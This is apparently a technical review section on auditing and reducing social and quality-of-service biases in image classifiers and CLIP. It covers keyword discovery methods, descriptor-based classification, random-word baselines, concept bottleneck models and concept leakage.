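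Some methods produce the vocabulary automatically. Bias-to-Text, which Kim, Mo and colleagues, in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, introduced, starts from an image classifier and a set of pictures with correct labels. It has four steps:

1. Run the classifier and collect the pictures it gets wrong in each class.
2. Have a captioning model describe those pictures.
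3. Extract common keywords from the captions.
4. Score each keyword by its average CLIP similarity with the wrongly classified pictures minus its average similarity with the correctly classified ones.

A high score means that the word describes the failures better than the successes. One classifier that sorted CelebA photographs by hair colour was failing on blond men, and among blond people "man" scored 1.06 and "actress" −1.63 (on a larger scale than raw cosines). The subtraction in the last step removes words that describe every image equally well, such as "bird" in a set of bird pictures.

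To check the score, the team used Waterbirds, a test with pictures of waterbirds and landbirds against land or water backgrounds. They measured the classifier's accuracy on pictures that matched each keyword and found a correlation of −0.95 with the keyword's score. Such a strong correlation is close to guaranteed, because both quantities come from CLIP similarities and depend on whether a keyword is closer to the pictures the classifier got wrong than to the ones it got right.

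Retraining provides better evidence. Kim and colleagues used the keywords to sort the training pictures into groups, then retrained the classifier with a method that focuses on whichever group the classifier handles worst. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.7% to 90.4%, about the same as the 90.0% achieved with human group labels. Average accuracy fell only from 94.9% to 93.2%. When they ran Bias-to-Text on the retrained classifier, the keyword "man" no longer appeared.

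The method can also find problems that nobody thought to look for. On Dollar Street, a collection of photos of household objects from countries with different incomes, the keywords included "cave" for wardrobes and "fire" for stoves. The classifier failed on wardrobes in dark rooms and on stoves with open flames, both more common in poorer homes. But a keyword does not always indicate bias. In ImageNet, the word "bee" came up for pictures labelled "fly" because some of them actually showed bees.

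The captioning model limits what the method can find. Five captioning models all produced "man" for CelebA and "forest" for Waterbirds, but only one produced "rainforest". An attribute that captions rarely mention, such as skin tone, might never become a keyword even if it causes many of the mistakes.

### Classifier-to-Bias: proposing biases with a language model

Bias-to-Text needs labelled images, which someone who downloads a classifier may not have. In *CLASSIFIER-TO-BIAS*, Guimard, D'Incà and colleagues present a method that needs only the classifier and a description of its task. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, uses the description to propose attributes that might affect accuracy, each with several values. For the class "high cheekbones", one attribute was expression, with the values smiling, neutral and angry. The language model then writes a caption for each combination of class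 and value, and a search retrieves 20 images per caption. The captions serve as labels, so nobody has to annotate the images.

The bias score for a value is the classifier's accuracy on images with that value minus its average accuracy for the attribute's other values. If a classifier recognised high cheekbones in 90% of the smiling faces and 60% of both the neutral and the angry ones, the score for smiling would be 0.3. The real classifier worked better on smiling faces and worse on angry ones.

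Guimard and colleagues compared both methods on FaceXFormer, a classifier for facial attributes. CelebA has human labels for 40 attributes, so for each one the team could check whether any of the other 39 affected accuracy. They counted a difference of more than 5 percentage points as a real bias. For each real bias, they looked for a proposed bias with nearly the same meaning and checked whether its direction was correct.

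| Method | Found, right direction | Found, wrong direction | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-to-Text | 4.5% | 3.1% | 92.3% |
| Classifier-to-Bias, images from Bing | 12.3% | 6.9% | 80.8% |
| Classifier-to-Bias, images from a public web collection | 10.8% | 7.8% | 81.5% |

Classifier-to-Bias found more than twice as many of the known biases without using any labelled pictures, but it still missed about four in five. Strict word matching may explain some of these misses. A more worrying result is that, on ImageNet photographs labelled for factors such as orientation, the version that used the public web collection was no better than chance at giving the direction of the biases it found. Across four classifiers, it found about 11% of the biases in the right direction and 11% to 12% in the wrong one.

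The paper attributes the false results to noisy image searches and the open-ended proposals. In a check on CelebA, even among the top-ranked images, only slightly more than 40% matched captions that combined attributes. The small samples probably contribute too. With 20 images per caption, one extra mistake changes the accuracy by 5 points, which is as large as the threshold for counting a bias. Retrieving several hundred images per caption would reduce this noise but would not correct the search errors.

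Many proposed biases had no counterpart in the human labels, but some of these may be real. To test them, the team had another generative model label the pictures for each proposed bias and checked whether accuracy varied in the same way. On a scale from −1 to 1, agreement on CelebA was 0.22 to 0.25 for Classifier-to-Bias and 0.10 for Bias-to-Text. These figures are better than chance but too low for an auditor to accept a proposed bias unchecked.

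### Choosing between fixed and discovered vocabularies

A fixed vocabulary can't reveal a stereotype that its writers didn't think of. *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (2024) lists words that five generative models used for particular groups. One model's list for thin Latino people included "aggressive" and "criminal", which are in So-B-IT, but the lists for thin Indian people included "elephant" and "telemarketing", which are not. Hausladen and colleagues criticise word lists that researchers choose ad hoc, and take theirs from psychological research on how people judge one another. This makes the selection less arbitrary, but the words still cover only the kinds of judgement that the research describes.

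Discovered vocabularies have different gaps. Bias-to-Text and Classifier-to-Bias both look for differences in accuracy, so they need a task with right answers. No photograph of a face has a correct label for "bossy" or "terrorist", so neither method could have produced So-B-IT's main findings. They are better suited to finding unequal quality of service than stereotyped portrayals. The CelebA comparison also shows they miss most of the biases a plain list of 39 attributes would have caught.

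Fixed vocabularies also let auditors compare models. Ghate and colleagues could rank 131 CLIP models because all received the same texts. With discovered words, two models may produce different lists because their biases differ or because the captions happened to use different words. This matters most when an auditor checks whether an edit has worked, since a keyword that disappears from the list may still describe a group that the model treats badly.

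For most audits, it is best to write a fixed list of words before seeing any results, then use a discovery method to add to it. The auditor should look for new words on one set of photographs and test them on another, because a word chosen to describe failures in one set will tend to score well on that set. The auditor can add any words that still show a difference to the fixed list for later tests of the same model.

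## Classifying images by descriptors, and editing the descriptors

A classifier can also use a list of descriptors. If it labels a picture "hen" because the picture matches "a beak" and "feathers", an auditor can read those reasons and change any that encode a stereotype. *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models* (Menon and Vondrick, 2022) proposed such a method and used it to correct a bias in how CLIP recognises weddings. Other researchers later found that random words raised accuracy about as much as the descriptors did, so the descriptors may not be the real reasons for the decisions.

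### Classification by description

The method requires no training. For each class, Menon and Vondrick asked the language model GPT-3, "What are useful features for distinguishing a {category name} in a photo?" They wrote the start of the answer and ended it with a hyphen so that GPT-3 would continue with a bulleted list. Each item on the list became a descriptor. The descriptors for "killer whale" included "long, curved dorsal fin" and "large flippers".

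The program attaches each descriptor to the class name, as in "killer whale, which has large flippers". Menon and Vondrick kept the name because many descriptors are relative: a mouse's "long tail" is shorter than an elephant's "short tail". CLIP then computes the similarity score between the picture and each of these texts, and the program averages them:

class score = sum of the similarity scores for the class's descriptors ÷ number of descriptors

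The class with the highest score wins. Dividing by the number of descriptors means that classes with longer lists have no automatic advantage.

The user reads a class's descriptor scores to see why it won. Menon and Vondrick's project page (2023) includes a picture that the method labelled "breakfast burrito", with a class score of 31.4 (apparently the cosine multiplied by 100). "Eggs" scored 32.2, "a flour tortilla" 31.8 and "cheese" 30.7. The runner-up was "ceviche" at 28.2, and its best descriptor, "served with onions, peppers, and cilantro", scored 28.7. These scores are weak evidence that CLIP detected eggs and a tortilla. All seven burrito descriptors scored within 1.5 points of one another, and the lowest was still 2 points above the highest for ceviche. The scores would look much the same if they depended mostly on the words "breakfast burrito", which appear in all seven texts.

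On ImageNet, the method raised accuracy from 58.46% to 62.97% with ViT-B/32, a version of CLIP that cuts pictures into 32-pixel squares. Three other versions gained 3 to 4 points. However, the baseline used bare class names, without the 80 prompt templates OpenAI had written for ImageNet. Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, repeated the comparison with the usual opening "A photo of a" in both sets of texts. Menon and Vondrick's appendix has a comparison with all 80 templates.

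| Wording used on both sides | Class names only | With descriptors | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No template | 58.46% | 62.97% | 4.51 |
| "A photo of a" | 62.01% | 63.12% | 1.11 |
| All 80 templates | 63.37% | 63.76% | 0.39 |

Most of the gain from descriptors disappears when the baseline prompt includes an ordinary template such as "A photo of a". Such templates contain no information about the class, so much of the original improvement could have come from adding almost any words.

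Either model can also make mistakes that the accuracy figure doesn't show. GPT-3 described the taste and smell of jackfruit, which aren't visible in an image, and for "Vespa", which in ImageNet means the scooter, it described a wasp. CLIP matched "jaguar, which is a large, stocky cat" to stock photos of jaguars. An auditor can catch GPT-3's mistakes by reading the list of descriptors, but has to look at the images each descriptor retrieves to catch CLIP's.

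### The wedding edit

Menon and Vondrick noticed that both plain CLIP and their own method favoured Western weddings. GPT-3's descriptors usually described the groom as wearing a tuxedo. To study this, they collected 40 wedding photographs, ten each from West Africa, China, Japan and northern India. They added "wedding" to the 1,000 ImageNet classes and removed "bridegroom", which overlapped with it.

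They then copied the descriptor list for each tradition and replaced the words that applied only to Western weddings. For example, "a groom wearing a tuxedo" became a groom wearing a dashiki in the West African list and a kimono in the Japanese one. With the original, this made five lists. The program computed a class score for each list and labelled a picture "wedding" if any of the five scores was higher than every other class's score.

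Suppose a photograph of a Japanese wedding scores 0.24 on the Western list, 0.28 on the Japanese list and 0.27 on the highest-scoring other class. The original classifier would choose the other class, but the edited one would choose "wedding". Menon and Vondrick report that the edited classifier was much more accurate than CLIP on the non-Western weddings, though they describe the bias as only partly fixed.

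The edit changes the classifier but not CLIP itself. The embeddings stay the same, so a photo search for "wedding" with the same model would return the same pictures in the same order. The edit resembles adding the label "child" in OpenAI's audit, which also gave an unchanged model a better option.

The test is also small, with each photograph counting for 10 percentage points of its group's accuracy. The new descriptors name clothing from the same four traditions as the photographs, so the results don't show whether the edited classifier would do better on Ethiopian or Mexican weddings, for example. The comparison with CLIP changes both the descriptors and the number of chances the wedding class has to match an image. A fairer baseline would give CLIP five names for the class, such as "a Japanese wedding", and also use the best match.

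Menon and Vondrick did not report the edited classifier's false positives, which are pictures of other things that it labels as weddings. The new rule can only increase these, because every picture labelled a wedding under the original list keeps that label, and the other four lists can add more. If each list alone mislabelled 1% of other pictures, the five together would mislabel between 1% and 5%, depending on how much their mistakes overlapped. The additional mistakes would probably involve people in non-Western dress, such as a woman wearing a kimono at a festival. An edit meant to include a group could then produce a new stereotype about it. An easy check would be to run the edited classifier on the 50 test photographs in ImageNet's "kimono" class.

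### Several descriptions for every class

*Embracing Diversity* (Moayeri, Rabbat and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar idea to every class at once. Standard zero-shot classification represents each class by a single embedding, which suits typical examples best. CLIP recognised 97.3% of typical pears, but 45.2% of peeled ones and 30.3% of puréed ones. Averaging over a long list of descriptors doesn't solve this, because a puréed pear matches only a few of them and the rest lower its score.

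The team had the language model Vicuna-13B list ways that members of a class can differ, including an object's possible states, its subtypes, the things found near it, and the region or income level of the place where it was photographed. This gave hundreds of descriptions per class. An image's score for a class is the average over only the 16 descriptions that match it best, so a picture of a puréed pear can still score well as a pear. Because the same rule applies to every class, none gets the advantage that "wedding" had.

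They tested the method on Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs grouped by region and income, and on GeoDE, a similar collection grouped by region. All the methods used the 80 templates, so the baseline is fair.

| Accuracy (%) | Dollar Street, overall | Dollar Street, worst region | Dollar Street, worst income group | GeoDE, overall | GeoDE, worst region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
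| Class names only | 51.5 | 42.4 | 34.8 | 90.2 | 86.6 |
| Average over GPT-3-style descriptors | 49.8 | 41.1 | 32.9 | 91.3 | 88.1 |
| Average over random words | 51.4 | 42.7 | 35.0 | 91.6 | 89.1 |
| Average over the 16 closest descriptions | 52.7 | 44.0 | 37.2 | 91.8 | 89.1 |

On Dollar Street, the new method raised accuracy by about 2.5 points for the worst income group and 1.6 for the worst region. The gap between overall accuracy and accuracy for the worst income group narrowed only from 16.8 to 15.5 points. Menon and Vondrick's way of averaging descriptors did worse for that group than class names alone, so adding descriptors does not always make a classifier fairer.

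On GeoDE, random words did as well as the chosen descriptions for the worst region, so the gain may not depend on what the descriptions mean. Random words helped little on Dollar Street, which suggests that either the descriptions or the rule of using the 16 closest made a difference there. Testing random words with the same rule would show which.

Moayeri and colleagues also varied the number of descriptions that count. Lowering it at first raised accuracy both overall and for the worst classes, but below a certain point overall accuracy fell while the worst classes kept improving. When fewer descriptions count, a single description from the wrong class that happens to match the picture can more easily change the answer. The wedding rule has a similar risk because one list out of five is enough to win. These results concern quality of service and are not evidence that the method weakens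 stereotypes about people.

### Random words in place of descriptors

Roth and colleagues tested whether the content of descriptors matters. They kept the class name and replaced the descriptor with random words or characters, so that "waffle, which has a round shape" became something like "waffle, which has foot loud" or "waffle, which has jmhj, !J#m". With 30 such texts per class, average accuracy over eight datasets was 58.57%, compared with 58.56% for GPT-3's descriptors and 57.34% for class names alone. With two other versions of CLIP, GPT-3's descriptors did better than the random texts by 0.2 and 0.6 points.

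They attribute the gain mainly to averaging. The embedding of any one text about waffles depends partly on its wording, and averaging over many texts that contain "waffle" cancels out some of this effect. If they are right, a descriptive phrase like "a round shape" helps for the same reason as a random one like "foot loud".

If the meaning of the descriptors mattered, a class's best-matching descriptor should be especially informative, so the team tried using only the highest descriptor score for each class. Over 11 datasets, accuracy fell from 56.05% to 54.74%, slightly below the 55.01% for class names alone. This is weaker evidence than the random-word result, because relying on one descriptor also makes chance matches more harmful, as Moayeri and colleagues found.

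Training a classifier on descriptor scores doesn't remove the problem. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (Yan, Wang and colleagues) found that 512 random phrases worked as well as 512 attributes from GPT-3 on bird photographs, although random phrases did much worse when there were only 64.

Despite the equal accuracy, the descriptors may still have some meaning for CLIP. When Roth and colleagues gave each class the complete descriptor list of another class, average accuracy fell from 58.56% to 55.03%. It fell by almost 10 points for satellite images, whose classes are types of land, and by 3.5 points for ImageNet. It fell by only 0.3 points for breeds of cats and dogs, and not at all for photographs of 200 bird species. CLIP apparently uses a descriptor's general subject, so describing a forest as a motorway lowers accuracy, but makes little use of the details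 that distinguish one bird species from another. The same probably applies to photographs of doctors and nurses, which also share a general subject.

GPT-3's descriptors also changed more predictions than random words did, including on datasets where random words gave higher accuracy. Combining the two was more accurate than using random words alone. When the texts also named the general category, such as "food", adding GPT-3's descriptors to the random words raised average accuracy from 59.47% to 60.21%.

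Descriptors can matter much more when the model hasn't learned what the class name refers to. Menon and Vondrick added a few pictures of the word game Wordle, which became popular after OpenAI trained CLIP, to the 50,000 ImageNet test images. Given only the name, CLIP placed none of the Wordle pictures among its ten closest matches and returned keyboards instead. With descriptors, it found all of them. The test is tiny, but random words probably wouldn't have produced this result, because they don't describe what the game looks like.

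### Taking away the class name

Removing the class name from the texts isolates the effect of meaning more directly, because there is then no name to add random words to. *Visual-Semantic Decomposition and Partial Alignment for Document-based Zero-Shot Learning* (2024) includes such a comparison, in which CLIP matched pictures to longer documents about each class. Without the class name, accuracy fell from 57.6% to 14.1% for birds and from 71.0% to 18.2% for flowers. The paper's own model, designed to match pictures with documents, still reached 43.2% and 56.4% without the name. The documents therefore contained useful information that CLIP mostly did not use.

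Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, ran a similar test with short descriptions.

| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet | Birds | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 61.87 | 51.69 | 62.81 |
| Descriptions assigned at random, no name | 0.08 | 0.43 | 1.01 |
| Language model's descriptions, no name | 11.65 | 3.47 | 3.19 |
| Descriptions selected with labelled pictures, no name | 50.16 | 41.53 | 51.52 |

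With only the language model's descriptions, CLIP classifies ImageNet images far more accurately than random guessing, which would be right 0.1% of the time, so it does respond to the descriptions' meaning. But the descriptions alone are much too weak to explain the accuracy of a classifier that also has the class names, especially for birds and flowers.

The 50.16% in the last row is weaker evidence for descriptions than it looks, because the class names still contribute to it. For each picture, Ma and colleagues used the names to shortlist three candidate classes, then used labelled photographs to find the descriptions that best separated each candidate from the other two. Whenever the shortlist included the correct class, a random guess from it would be right a third of the time, so 0.1% is the wrong baseline for this result.

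Selecting descriptions with labelled pictures also favours any description that separates the classes, whether or not it describes them. In one version of their test, Ma and colleagues used the class name once, alongside the selected descriptions. On flowers, accuracy was 66.37% when they selected from GPT-3's descriptions and 66.12% when they selected from a random pool, so nearly all the improvement over the class name alone came from the selection. On satellite images, accuracy was 49.89% with GPT-3's descriptions, 40.82% with the random pool and 40.92% with the class name alone, so the meaning of the descriptions did matter there. Ma and colleagues conclude that well-chosen descriptions help through their meaning, which is convincing for some datasets but not for flowers.

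### What CLIP responds to in a description

Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024), in *If CLIP Could Talk*, looked for the descriptions that encoder models match most closely to pictures. They trained a language model to write texts about each class, rewarding it when the texts had high similarity scores with pictures of that class. They tested seven encoder models on six datasets, and the resulting texts gave higher accuracy than the 80 standard templates in 33 of the 42 combinations.

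Many of these texts contained no useful information about the class. In 26 of the 33 successful cases, phrases like "Click to enlarge photo of" produced much or nearly all of the improvement. Informative texts alone improved accuracy in 19 cases, and in 15 of those, much of the improvement came from facts that do not describe appearance, such as where a bird lives. When CLIP classified flowers, texts with only non-visual facts gave 73.5% accuracy, compared with 66.9% for texts that described appearance and 63.3% for the templates. The exact counts are uncertain because ChatGPT sorted the texts into these types, and its labels matched the researchers' judgement 86% to 88% of the time.

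These results are consistent with contrastive training on web captions, which include website instructions and facts about habitat as well as descriptions of what is visible. A descriptor can therefore score highly because it resembles the captions that usually accompany such pictures, even if the picture lacks the feature it names.

The useful descriptions also varied between models. For flowers, the descriptions written for CLIP often mentioned plant family and size, while those for ALIGN, a similar model from Google, more often mentioned parts and colours. Each model did better with its own descriptions than with the other's. An auditor who switches encoders should therefore check the descriptors again, even if the list and the classes stay the same.

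### Reading a descriptor as a reason

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model used. Moayeri and colleagues call their explanations faithful because the 16 descriptions shown to the user are exactly the ones that determine the class score. The score is indeed calculated from these descriptions, which is an advantage over explanations that a second model writes afterwards. But an auditor also needs a high score for "wears a tie" to mean that the model detected a tie. The experiments with random words and missing class names show that the label on a score can be misleading even when the arithmetic is exact. In *Doubly Right Object Recognition*, Mao (2023) tested whether models give both the right label and the right reason, and likewise found that image-language models often chose the wrong reasons.

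The class name in each text can make a classifier socially biased even when its descriptors look neutral because they never mention gender. Suppose a hospital's classifier uses the texts "nurse, who wears scrubs" and "nurse, who carries a clipboard". If CLIP associates the word "nurse" with women, both texts will score higher for a woman than for a man in the same clothes. An auditor would see this difference in the scores for "wears scrubs" and might blame the clothing. Deleting that descriptor would not help, because the other texts would still contain the word "nurse".

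Two easy checks would help the auditor. The first is to score each descriptor without the class name and see whether the difference between groups remains. The second is to replace the new words with random ones after an edit and measure the improvement again. If West African weddings were recognised just as well after "dashiki" was replaced with "foot loud", the word "dashiki" would not be the reason for the improvement. None of the studies described here ran these checks on descriptors of people, so it is unknown how far the findings on birds, flowers and household objects carry over to occupations.

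Removing class names from all the texts would eliminate this source of bias, but in Ma and colleagues' test it cut ImageNet accuracy from 61.87% to 11.65%. To recover the lost accuracy, a developer needs labelled images to train a classifier that learns how much weight to give each descriptor for each class.

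## Building a concept bottleneck and checking that its concepts mean what they say

A concept bottleneck is a classifier that predicts the class from concept scores alone. An auditor can see how much "a necktie" counts towards "doctor" and change that weight, but this only helps if the score for "a necktie" measures neckties. Several studies have found that concept scores can support accurate predictions without measuring the concepts they are named after.

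### Bottlenecks trained on human labels

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built bottlenecks for two tasks in which people had already labelled the concepts. One model graded arthritis in knee X-rays from ten signs that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs. The other identified 200 bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The first part of each model scores the concepts, and the second part predicts the class.

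The developer can train the two parts separately, so that the second part learns from the human concept labels, or train both at once, which lets the first part adjust its concept scores in any way that helps to predict the class. On birds, joint training had an error rate of 19.9%, compared with 24.0% for separate training and 17.5% for an ordinary network with no concepts. On X-rays, the bottlenecks did slightly better than the ordinary network.

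A person can also correct a concept score and get a new prediction. Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the typical error from over 0.4 grades to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. But in one model trained jointly with little weight on concept accuracy, substituting the true concept values made the predictions slightly worse. The part that predicts from the concept scores had apparently learned to use information in them other than the named concepts.

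Concept bottlenecks can make a classifier less dependent on misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test images, and the jointly trained bottleneck misclassified 48.2%. Attributes like black wings occur in many species and therefore appear against many backgrounds, which makes it harder for the model to confuse the attribute with the background.

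### Bottlenecks built on a frozen model

Few image collections come with human concept labels. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, used a language model and CLIP instead. Their method starts from a frozen image model, meaning one whose own weights stay fixed, and has four steps:

1. GPT-3 lists the most important features for recognising each class, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to.
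2. A program deletes concepts that are longer than 30 characters, too similar to a class name or to another concept, or a poor match for every training picture.
3. CLIP computes a similarity score for every training picture and concept. The program trains a layer that converts the frozen model's embeddings into concept scores that follow CLIP's, and drops any concept for which the two don't agree well enough.
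4. A linear layer learns one weight for each pair of concept and class. A penalty during training sets most of the weights to zero, leaving 25 to 35 per class.

Filtering out class names avoids one problem with classification by description, where every text about nurses contained the word "nurse". Asking GPT-3 for things seen around a class could introduce another problem, because it may list stereotyped surroundings when the classes are kinds of people. An auditor should read GPT-3's list before anyone trains a model on it.

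On ImageNet, the method produced 4,505 concepts and reached 72.0% accuracy. The original network reached 76.1%, or 74.4% with an equally sparse final layer. Some later methods skip the trained layer in step 3 and use CLIP's similarity scores directly. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) still follows the general recipe, with two of the same prompts, now given to GPT-4, and several of the same filters.

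### How much each concept contributes

Before the final layer, the program standardises each concept score by subtracting its average over the training pictures and dividing by its standard deviation. Then:

contribution of a concept to a class = weight × standardised concept score

The classifier predicts the class with the highest total. Suppose a classifier with two classes and three concepts is given a photograph of a man with a stethoscope and a necktie. The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the constant that the layer adds to each class.

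| Concept | Score | Weight, doctor | Contribution, doctor | Weight, nurse | Contribution, nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a stethoscope | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| scrubs | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| a necktie | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.80 | −0.3 | −0.60 |
| Total | | | 1.50 | | 0.30 |

The classifier predicts "doctor" because of the necktie. A woman with the same stethoscope and scrubs but no tie might have a necktie score of −0.5, where zero means an average match rather than no tie. Her totals would be 0.50 for "doctor" and 1.05 for "nurse". The necktie is a proxy, a feature that stands in for a protected attribute, in this case gender.

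Setting both necktie weights to zero gives the man and the woman the same totals, 0.70 for "doctor" and 0.90 for "nurse", but the classifier then labels both of them nurses. The next section describes an experiment with this kind of edit on ImSitu, a set of photographs of people doing things.

Edits can also change predictions on pictures that the editor never looked at. Oikarinen and colleagues changed ten weights in their ImageNet classifier to fix particular mistakes. On the 50,000 test pictures, the changes corrected 38 predictions and made 17 correct ones wrong.

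### Scores that respond to context

In *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) tested whether CLIP's scores depend on a concept being visible. They chose concepts that usually go with one class, such as a part of a bird, and compared three sets of pictures: that class with the part visible, that class without the part visible, and a different class that lacks the part.

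For birds, the average scores were 15.58 with the part visible, 15.61 without it, and 12.73 for the other class (the cosine is apparently multiplied by 100). In half of the comparisons, the pictures without the part scored higher than those with it. For architectural features of monuments and for parts of ImageNet objects, this happened 40% of the time. CLIP's scores depended mostly on the class pictured. If the same is true of photographs of people, "a stethoscope" could score highly for anyone whose appearance CLIP associates with doctors, whether or not one is visible.

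### Concept leakage

Concept leakage occurs when concept scores carry information unrelated to what the concepts' names mean. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) gives the standard example, in which a bottleneck classifies handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The experimenters removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no". The bottleneck should therefore have done no better than chance, but it was right about 69% of the time.

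This is possible because the scores are probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers. One digit might get 0.01 for "is a 4" and another 0.04. Both round to "no", but the difference reflects the digit's shape, and the second part of the model can learn which shapes tend to belong to odd digits. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) reports 67.3% accuracy with probabilities in a version of the test, and 50.5% after rounding each one to yes or no.

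Rounding can discard useful information, because a probability near one half can indicate that a picture is ambiguous. It also may not stop leakage entirely, as *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* warns that information may leak whatever form the concepts take. Comparing accuracy before and after rounding is still useful, since a large drop suggests that the named concepts have little to do with the task.

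### Measuring leakage when the class is gender

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, measured leakage in bottlenecks that predicted gender on CelebA, the set of celebrity photographs, from 39 other attributes, such as glasses and hair colour. They ranked the attributes by how strongly the human labels for each were correlated with gender, starting with the weakest. They then trained two simple classifiers to predict gender from the first attribute, from the first two, and so on. One used the human labels and the other used the bottleneck's concept scores. Accuracy here is the F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses into a number from 0 to 1:

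leakage = average of the gaps in favour of the concept scores ÷ (1 − average F1 with human labels)

Steps where the human labels predict gender better than the concept scores count as zero. If the human labels gave an F1 score of 0.6 at every step and the concept scores gave 0.9, leakage would be 0.3 ÷ 0.4, or 0.75. A leakage of zero means that the concept scores never predict gender better than the human labels do.

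| Source of the concept labels | Gender prediction (F1) | Concept accuracy | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| CLIP scores used directly | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| CLIP, with the label-free method | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| LLaVA, a generative model | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 |

All five bottlenecks predicted gender almost perfectly, but those trained without human labels predicted the concepts much less accurately. Concept accuracy is measured as the area under the ROC curve. Random guessing normally gives 0.5 on this measure, so the paper may use a rescaled version, and comparing rows is safer than relying on the values themselves. Even the bottleneck trained on human labels leaked, most of all through "big lips" and "bald". Some of this may be legitimate detail, because a graded score can reflect how full someone's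 lips are, while a human label is only yes or no. Even so, an auditor trying to remove gender from a classifier would achieve little by deleting "a necktie" if "big lips" also encodes gender.

Other measures use mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) defines concepts-task leakage as the information a concept score has about the class beyond what the true concept has, and interconcept leakage as the extra information the score has about another concept. These measures predicted how well models responded when someone corrected their concepts. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) tested a related measure, mainly on synthetic data, and found that its stability depends on the kind of classifier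 that estimates the information.

A low leakage score can also be misleading. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the model with the lowest leakage scores, 0.0017 and 0.0000, predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts. Its concept scores show little leakage because the prediction doesn't depend on them.

### Random scores in place of named concepts

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that a bottleneck on a frozen model can be accurate even if its concepts mean nothing. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, x and y, and two meaningless concepts have the scores 2x + y and x − y. If the scores are 7 and 2, then x must be 3 and y must be 1. The final layer can therefore recover the embedding and classify it as if there were no bottleneck.

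For an embedding a with d numbers, the random scores are c = σ(Pa). P is a table of random numbers with K rows, one per score, and σ is a function that limits each score to a fixed range. The proof makes three assumptions:

- The embeddings vary in only m independent directions, so that a = Uz, where U lists the directions and z contains m numbers.
- The original classifier multiplies the embedding by a table of weights W and converts the results into shares that add up to 100%, a conversion called softmax.
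- There are at least as many random scores as directions (K ≥ m), and σ is reversible.

The following classifier then gives exactly the same predictions as the original:

h(c) = softmax(W · U(PU)⁺σ⁻¹(c))

From right to left, σ⁻¹ undoes the limiting function and gives Pa, which equals PUz. The pseudo-inverse (PU)⁺ solves these K equations for the m numbers in z. Multiplying z by U restores the embedding a, and W and softmax then produce class probabilities as in the original classifier.

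Real embeddings probably don't fit the first assumption exactly. Schmalwasser and colleagues cite a theorem that also covers curved sets of embeddings. In that case, enough random scores preserve the distances between images, although the final classifier may have to be more complex. The proof also shows only that such a classifier exists, not that training will find it. The weights in the formula generally spread over all K scores, so rebuilding the embedding should be harder when the final layer is limited to about 30 weights per class.

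The experiments support the main point. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, accuracy rose with the number of random scores and approached that of the classifier without a bottleneck. Bottlenecks with named concepts were only slightly more accurate than those with the same number of random scores. Yan and colleagues had found something similar with 512 random phrases, but the random scores here don't involve words.

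This shows that accuracy can't be used to tell good concepts from random numbers, because both could preserve enough of the embedding. The named concepts may still be meaningful. To tell the two apart, the team used Elements, a synthetic set of pictures of shapes, such as a "red striped square", for which the correct concepts are known. They compared the usual final classifier, which learns from the concept scores, with one that applies the correct rule for getting from concepts to classes.

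| How the concepts were learned | Concept accuracy | Accuracy, learned classifier | Accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, same kind of pictures | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct labels, very different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned classifier is almost perfect in every row, even when the concepts are wrong, because it can learn to use any information in the scores. With Grounding DINO's labels, the correct rule does barely better than guessing among the 36 classes. Grounding DINO rarely detected the concepts that were present, but its concept accuracy is still 85%, probably because most concepts are absent from any one picture. CLIP and Grounding DINO learned mostly from natural images, so they may label ordinary photographs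 better than these shapes.

### Shifted pictures and systematic labelling errors

Schmalwasser and colleagues trace unfaithful concepts to two causes. The first is a difference between the images used to train the concept and the images the classifier will process. For example, a developer might train the concept "striped" on abstract patterns, then apply it to clothing. The embeddings of the two kinds of image may differ so much that the learned score no longer works.

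To check for this, the auditor trains a simple classifier on the embeddings to tell the two sets of pictures apart. If ε is its error rate, the estimated difference between the sets is 2(1 − 2ε). An error rate of 50% gives 0, which means the sets look alike to the classifier, 10% gives 1.6, and zero gives the maximum of 2. On Elements, this estimate correlated with the actual errors in the concepts at more than 0.9. The check needs no concept labels, but a high value is only a warning, because the two sets could differ in lighting, for example, without affecting how well the model recognises stripes.

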